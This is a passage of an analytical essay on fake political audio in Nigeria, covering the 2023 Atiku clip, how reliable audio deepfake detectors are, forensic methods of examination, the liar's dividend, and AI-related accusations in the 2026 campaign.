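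In a later case, police did arrest a suspect. Ifechukwu Dennis was held in 2026 over fake voice notes of Bola Tinubu, by then president, according to the OECD's *Suspect Arrested for AI-Generated Fake Voice Note of Nigerian President* (2026). But an arrest does not necessarily identify the forger. A content creator quoted by TheNigeriaLawyer argued that Dennis may only have reposted the material, and complained that the police had relied on his own preliminary video about the case. Tracing the Atiku clip through the accounts that shared it would likewise not necessarily reveal who made it.

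### How far audio detectors can be trusted now

Fake-voice detectors have improved a great deal since 2023, at least when their training data resembles the recordings they have to judge. For *Fake Speech Wild*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 254 hours of real and fake speech from four media platforms. Detectors trained partly on this material had an average equal error rate of 3.54 percent. This means that, when set to make both kinds of error equally often, they missed an average of 3.54 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged the same share of genuine clips.

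Detectors do worse in unfamiliar conditions. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AT-ADD*, ran a competition with compression, background noise, re-recorded playback and voice generators that the detectors had not been trained on. They scored entries by macro-F1, which combines missed clips and false flags into one score for real clips and one for fakes, then averages the two. The best baseline system scored 76.73 percent and the winner 90.71 percent. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found ten detectors fairly robust to noise but much more vulnerable to compression, which is present in the Atiku clip. The clip is also a conversation, and Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, found conversational speech, such as interviews and social media clips, consistently the hardest to secure.

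Language adds further uncertainty. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages, which did not include Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. The detectors caught between 0.81 and 93.33 percent of fakes in English and between 0.22 and 99.62 percent in Swahili, so choosing the wrong detector can matter more than the language.

High detection rates also have to be weighed against false alarms. AASIST3 was the best detector in both English and Swahili, but at the threshold the researchers used, it had wrongly rejected about 41 percent of genuine clips in the calibration data. If it flagged 93 percent of fake Nigerian recordings and 41 percent of genuine ones, a fake would be about 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine recording. A flag would then raise the probability that a recording was fake from 50 percent to only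 about 69 percent.

No published test appears to give an error rate for Nigerian-accented English. The detector in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) showed no bias by first language or location when judging genuine speech, and its few mistakes involved poor recordings. But Lois Ugbede, an editor at the fact-checking organisation Dubawa, told Techpoint Africa for *How AI could disrupt Nigeria’s 2027 election* that detectors struggle with local languages and with code-switching, or moving between languages. The closest measurement is for Vietnamese speech. *VietPrism* (2026) found that code-switching raised one detector's equal error rate by up to 7.1 percentage points on speech from a commercial generator. These problems matter less for the Atiku clip, whose published transcript is in English.

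Journalists using public tools get mixed results. In August 2025, DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* tested detectors on ten clips. Hiya's detector got four right, and Deepfake Total got seven. A third service, DeepFake-O-Meter, offered six audio models, whose estimates for a single clip sometimes ranged from 0.1 to 99 percent. DW also warns that if a user uploads a video to DeepFake-O-Meter, the service chooses models that mainly examine the picture. The fact-checkers probably made a very similar mistake with Deepware.

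### What a sound examination would need

An examiner should start by collecting the earliest copies of the Atiku clip, including any that people still have on WhatsApp, and separating the sound from the picture. The examiner would then mark where each voice starts and stops and test each passage separately, because a few cloned words might not show up in a single score for the whole clip.

In *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026), DUBAWA did something like this with the fake Tinubu voice notes. It split the audio into its three notes, which Hiya's detector scored 45, 2 and 48 out of 100 for authenticity, and tested two genuine Tinubu speeches as controls, which scored 97 and 77. This was far better practice than anyone had applied to the Atiku clip. But the controls were television broadcasts, while the suspect notes had been through WhatsApp and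 then a TikTok video. For a fair comparison, the examiner should send genuine speech by Atiku, Okowa and Tambuwal, along with known clones and splices of their voices, through the same apps before scoring the recordings.

Since the clip is probably a splice, a synthetic speech detector could at most show whether the forger had cloned a few missing words. But short samples are harder to judge, and Hiya says its tool needs at least one second of audio, so a cloned word as short as "rig" would be too brief to test on its own.

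An examiner could look for the joins in the background sound. Mains electricity often leaves a faint, steady hum in a recording, and a cut can interrupt the hum's regular pattern. Chijioke reported that Lawrence Abu Hamdan of the audio investigation group Earshot told journalists to look for such breaks. However, phones and messaging apps may have removed the hum, so its absence would prove nothing.

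The most useful step would be to compare the leaked audio with the tape of Tambuwal's Sunday Trust interview, which requires no detector. People do not say a long phrase twice with exactly the same timing. If the line about "certain fundamentals and indices" came from that interview, the timing of its syllables should match the tape almost exactly, after correction for any change of speed. Dubawa used a similar approach on a video in which Obi seemed to praise the ruler of Burkina Faso. Deepware and another tool did not conclusively detect the cloned voice, but Dubawa found the original broadcasts, in which Obi had not praised him.

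Sunday Trust may still have its tape. If the tape matches the leaked audio and the newspaper never released it, finding out how the forger got a copy could lead to the forger. If it does not match, Tambuwal may have used the same phrases in a broadcast interview, and the search would have to continue there.

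## How the case was used from 2023 to 2026 and whether it shows a liar's dividend

No new test since 2023 seems to have changed what is known about the Atiku clip, but writers on AI and elections have kept citing it, usually as a deepfake. Most of them leave out the likelier explanation, that someone joined real recordings by hand. The case has also come up in discussions of the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. Atiku probably faced nearly the opposite problem, a doctored recording presented as real.

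### From "AI-manipulated" to "deepfake"

*The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023), the 2023 internet freedom survey by Freedom House, a Washington organisation that rates political and civil liberties, reported that an "AI-manipulated audio clip" had purportedly implicated an opposition presidential candidate in plans to rig the vote. It did not name Atiku or explain how anyone knew that AI was involved.

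The essay uses the clip as an example in a passage about generative AI, which it says people had used in at least 16 countries to distort political or social information. It says this count is probably too low because it is hard to verify that AI made something, but the same difficulty can also make a count too high. Elsewhere, the essay describes a Turkish election video as "clips spliced together" and treats it as an example of older methods. TheCable and CDD both thought the Atiku clip was made by joining real recordings, so it is probably also an example of older methods.

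Hannah Ajakaiye, a journalist who founded the fact-checking project FactsMatterNG, called the clip "a deepfake audio" in IST's *Q&A* (2024), an interview with the Institute for Security and Technology. Asked which tools people had used to make the election's deepfakes, she said this was not known, and that the fact-checks "generally mentioned that they were created with AI". She therefore probably took the label from the fact-checks, whose evidence does not support it.

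Ajakaiye said that shallow fakes, made with conventional editing, were more common in 2023, but that deepfakes had a greater impact on public discourse. The Atiku clip is one of her main examples of a deepfake. If it was spliced by hand, it is instead evidence for the impact of shallow fakes.

She also suggested, based on the clip's timing, that a campaign could have commissioned it. The timing fits, but a lone supporter of a rival party would also have wanted to release it just before the vote.

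In 2026 Techpoint Africa wrote without qualification that TheCable's fact-checkers "later found the audio to be a deepfake". It dated the recording to "a few days before" the election, although the earliest traceable posts and TheCable's verdict both date from the day before. The article relies on one of the original fact-checks, so it adds no evidence that anyone used AI.

Other claims about the 2023 election have also changed in the retelling. A Deutsche Welle article, republished as allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), describes "deepfakes falsely linking candidates to terror-related activities". IST had used similar wording, but it described deepfakes separately from paid posts that linked candidates to militant or separatist groups. Funk and colleagues likewise attributed the stories about militants to paid influencers. Deutsche Welle may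 have been referring to other cases, but it gives no examples.

### Its effect on voters

Nobody appears to have measured whether the clip changed any votes. Funk and colleagues wrote only that it "threatened to inflame" partisan animosity and doubts about the electoral system. Ajakaiye said the clip had some impact on people's perceptions, "judging by the audio's viral spread". Techpoint Africa wrote that it sent "shock waves" through social media and tainted political conversations, but gave no figures.

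Viral spread is weak evidence that a recording persuaded anyone. People forward recordings to mock them or to ask whether they are real, and many of those who shared this one probably opposed Atiku already. A survey taken that weekend would also have had trouble separating the clip's effect from existing opposition, since supporters of rival parties were more likely to have heard it. A better test would be to play the clip to a random half of a group of voters and compare their answers with the other half's.

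Ajakaiye's own explanation suggests that the clip had little effect on votes. She thought it worked through confirmation bias, strengthening an existing belief that politicians rig elections. Someone who already believed this about Atiku was probably not going to vote for him. The clip could still have made such people less willing to accept the result, but nobody seems to have measured that either.

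### What the liar's dividend requires

Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2018), in *Deep Fakes*, introduced the term. They argued that deepfakes help liars escape the consequences of things they really said or did. Three conditions follow from this definition:

1. The recording is genuine.
2. The person it incriminates falsely says that it is fake.
3. The person benefits, for example by keeping support that the recording would otherwise have cost.

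Deepfakes are to blame only if the public's knowledge of them also made the lie more believable.

The Atiku clip very probably fails the first condition, because the Tambuwal voice repeats answers from a newspaper interview. The clip could still meet it if a forger padded a real conversation between Atiku and Okowa with Tambuwal's answers, because the party's denial would then have hidden something true. Nobody has produced any evidence of such a conversation.

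If the clip is a fabrication, the second condition fails too. The PDP's spokesman, Debo Ologunagba, was probably wrong to say that the forger had cloned the voices, but the denial would still not be a lie.

It is unknown whether the denial helped Atiku. Even if it did, keeping votes by truthfully rejecting a forgery is not a liar's dividend.

The case is much closer to another danger that Chesney and Citron described. In *Deep Fakes*, they imagine a fake video, released the day before an election, that seems to show a candidate making an inflammatory statement. Atiku's clip was audio, and the forger may not have used machine learning, but otherwise the scenario fits well.

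The case does show how easy a false denial would have been. The PDP blamed AI on the day the clip spread, it did not need to produce evidence, and polling units opened the next morning. The only scanner the fact-checkers named could not examine voices. If the three men had planned to rig the vote, their spokesmen could have issued the same statements, and voters would have had no reliable technical way to check them in time.

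AI's contribution to this is harder to judge. Politicians could call a recording doctored before AI, and Atiku's aide Phrank Shaibu mainly described an old-fashioned montage. A false denial also carries some risk, since an original file or a witness may turn up later. But that risk is small if the election is the next day and the other side has to find the proof.

### The Nigerian cases that Ajakaiye chose

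When the interviewer asked about liar's dividends in Nigeria, Ajakaiye did not mention Atiku. She gave three other examples: a former state governor who said a video of him taking bribes was manipulated, Tinubu stumbling over a word at a town hall meeting, and Obi's call with Bishop Oyedepo.

The Tinubu example is the most straightforward of these. His media handlers said the video was manipulated, and Ajakaiye said it was not. The audience at a town hall meeting can also say what happened. However, a shallow fake that circulated during the same campaign showed Tinubu facing criticism for an incoherent answer at Chatham House in London. Reuters debunked it, but a voter who had heard about that fake might reasonably have doubted the real video too.

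Obi's case is less certain. He and Oyedepo probably did speak, but someone may have edited the recording, so part of his denial could be true. Ajakaiye did not name the governor or date the bribery video. She also gave no evidence that any of the three men benefited, so her examples meet at most the first two conditions.

### Experiments on whether false denials work

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the third condition with five preregistered survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, using four real scandals involving American politicians. Across the five experiments, 11,820 participants read about the scandals, and in two of them another 3,467 saw video. The researchers then showed participants hypothetical responses from the politicians and measured support for them, belief in the scandal and trust in the media.

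The false denials used two strategies. One, which the researchers call informational uncertainty, encourages people to doubt that anyone can tell what is true. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, did this by responding to images of police violence in Catalonia with talk of "fake photos". The other, oppositional rallying, blames political enemies so that supporters will defend the politician. The researchers compared these denials with silence, an apology and a simple denial that did not mention misinformation.

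Both strategies raised support when participants had read about the scandal, and they worked broadly across party lines. They raised it more than silence or an apology did, and at least as much as a simple denial. They mostly failed against video, although oppositional rallying had some success in one experiment. The strategies did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal and generally did not reduce trust in the media. Some participants may therefore have supported the politician because the denial gave them an excuse to, rather than because it persuaded them. In a further experiment, fact-checking eliminated the benefit.

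If "this is a deepfake" works only about as well as "I didn't do it", much of the benefit comes from denying the scandal at all, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed.

Both strategies appear in the PDP's statements, even though the denial was probably true. Shaibu's remark that AI could make dead people seem to deliver speeches cast doubt on recordings in general, and both spokesmen blamed rival parties. Voters could not have told from these statements whether the party was lying.

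The experiments do not show how much these statements helped Atiku. None of them tested leaked audio, which may be more convincing than a written report but less so than video. Nigerian voters may also react differently from Americans, especially if they already expect politicians to rig elections.

### A denial that failed in Sudan

A Sudanese case from 2023 meets the first two conditions but probably not the third. A recording spread of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others expressing unpopular views about Sudan's 2018 revolution and its political leaders. On 16 July, Ardol posted a joint statement with one of them, Nour Al-Daem Taha, blaming AI. "It is now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even those who are deceased," he wrote. Shaibu had made almost the same argument five months earlier. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that investigations found the recording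 was authentic.

Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post. Of these, 91.4 percent expressed distrust of the statement, 2.9 percent expressed uncertainty and 1.9 percent, or two comments, expressed belief. The most common reason for distrust was that the recording seemed too sophisticated for AI, with inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Other comments called for Ardol to take responsibility or cited his bad reputation.

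For comparison, Mohamed studied 106 comments on a March 2024 post with an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Most commenters (82.1 percent) distrusted this post too, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. More of them distrusted the person who posted it, and some accepted the recording as real but defended what al-Burhan seemed to say.

These figures do not measure Sudanese opinion. Comments with many likes tend to match the views of whoever is already reading the thread, and people who believed Ardol may have had no reason to reply. Mohamed also coded distrust of the whole post, not just of the recording. Still, almost nobody in the thread took Ardol's side, so it is hard to see much benefit to him there. The case is better described as an attempt to gain a liar's dividend than as the textbook example Mohamed calls it.

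People can also reject genuine footage because they want to. Early in Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army claimed that the rival commander Hemedti (Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo) was dead and that videos of him were fake. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports in which 47.4 percent of the 378 respondents who had later seen a video of Hemedti distrusted it or were unsure about it. If Nigerian voters behaved similarly, many would have judged the Atiku clip by what they already thought of him, and the PDP's explanation would have mattered less.

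### Whether the case was early

Even if the Atiku case was not a liar's dividend, it could be an early example of a politician blaming technology for a damaging recording, although several similar denials are older.

| Date | Who denied the evidence | What he blamed | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Ayodele Fayose, Nigerian governor | Software that recreated his voice | Disputed |
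| 2017 | Jim Fouts, American mayor | "Phony, engineered tapes" | Genuine, according to experts |
| 2017 | Alfonso Dastis, Spanish foreign minister | "Fake photos" | Genuine, according to experts |
| February 2023 | Atiku, through his spokesmen | Splicing and AI | Very probably fabricated |
| April 2023 | Peter Obi, Nigerian candidate | Fake audio | Probably a real call, possibly edited |
| April 2023 | Palanivel Thiagarajan, Indian state politician | Machine-generated audio | At least one clip genuine |
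| July 2023 | Mubarak Ardol, Sudanese politician | AI | Genuine |

Schiff and colleagues describe the two cases from 2017, and Funk and colleagues describe Thiagarajan's. Ajakaiye's bribery case may also predate the Atiku clip, but this can't be confirmed without a date.

Fayose blamed voice software eight years before the PDP did, and Chesney and Citron had posted their paper by July 2018. The PDP was early only in blaming AI voice cloning, a few months before the Indian and Sudanese politicians made similar claims. IST suggests in its introduction to the Ajakaiye interview that Nigeria's election was perhaps the first in the world marred by deepfakes and similar disinformation. The Atiku clip is weak evidence for this, since nobody has established that its maker used machine learning.

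### The disputes of 2026

Nigeria votes again on 16 January 2027. Atiku is now the candidate of the African Democratic Congress (ADC), and his opponents again include Tinubu and Obi. Accusations about AI have become routine in the campaign.

Tinubu's adviser Bayo Onanuga correctly said that the Tinubu voice notes DUBAWA tested in May 2026 were fake, but he blamed the wrong person for spreading them. On 26 May Martins Otse, a social media commentator known as VeryDarkMan, posted a video in which he played an old clip of Tinubu promising electricity. Someone kept the start of the video but replaced Tinubu's promise with the fake voice notes. Onanuga demanded that VeryDarkMan "face the weight of the law" for spreading the audio. The fact-checking organisation FactCheckHub then found that the audio was not in VeryDarkMan's original video, according to ICIR's *Police arrest suspect behind fake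 Tinubu AI audio, says Presidency*. On 4 June Onanuga announced the arrest of another man, Ifechukwu Dennis.

Later accounts repeated the false accusation that VeryDarkMan had shared the audio. Development Diaries' *Nigeria Wants to Fight AI Deepfakes Before 2027* did so while criticising the calls for prosecution because they came before any public forensic evidence of who had made the audio. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, also repeats the accusation. Yet VeryDarkMan's original was still on Instagram, so anyone could compare the two versions.

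In October, on the morning of Tinubu's campaign launch in Kaduna, the APC campaign's spokesman, Dele Alake, accused Atiku and the ADC of planning to discredit the rally with "Artificial Intelligence, deepfake videos, and counterfeit documents". The journalist Ezekiel Obi (2026) noted in *APC alleges Atiku, ADC plot to discredit Tinubu's Kaduna campaign rally* that Alake gave no evidence linking Atiku or the ADC to the alleged plot.

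Alake's two examples did not require AI. One was a photograph of a security vehicle near an APC billboard, which he said people had shared with a false explanation. The other was a letter in which Kaduna's governor seemed to say that the state had released 2.3 trillion naira for the rally. Alake said this was more than the state's budgets for 2024, 2025 and 2026 combined, and the budget figures reported in *Kaduna rally* (Taiwo-Obalonye, 2026) do add up to less, about 2.23 trillion naira. This is a good reason to doubt the letter, but not evidence that Atiku's campaign wrote it.

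Alake also predicted that "old, doctored, and deepfake videos" would appear during the rally to show that residents resented the APC. His warning comes closer to the liar's dividend than anything the PDP said in 2023, because it gave supporters a reason to dismiss unflattering footage before anyone had filmed it. It would count as one only if it also led people to reject a genuine video, and neither report describes a case of this.

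Shaibu, who had denied the 2023 recording on Atiku's behalf, answered for him again, saying that Alake should produce "names, dates and forensic findings" (Ukaibe, 2026, *Atiku Replies APC Says I Don’t Need AI Manipulation*). The demand was fair, but Shaibu himself had offered no evidence in 2023 when he blamed the APC and the Labour Party for the recording.

Three weeks later Atiku accused the Presidency of using AI to create campaign crowds, and joked that its software had forgotten "that people do not fly". *Atiku mocks Tinubu presidency over alleged AI-Generated rally crowds* (Ezekiel Obi, 2026) reports no forensic test of the images. Lois Ugbede of DUBAWA told Deutsche Welle that parties were using inflated crowds to exaggerate their support, but she did not name the parties.

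The same Deutsche Welle article describes a more likely case of the liar's dividend. Akintunde Babatunde, who directs the Centre for Journalism, Innovation and Development, described a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then claimed the clips were manipulated. Babatunde gave this as an example of how people can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated. The article does not name the lawmaker or report whether anyone believed the denial.

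INEC's preliminary voter register reportedly contains AI-generated images. The commission's chairman, Joash Amupitan, said INEC was investigating and announced a unit to monitor AI-related threats and detect deepfakes.
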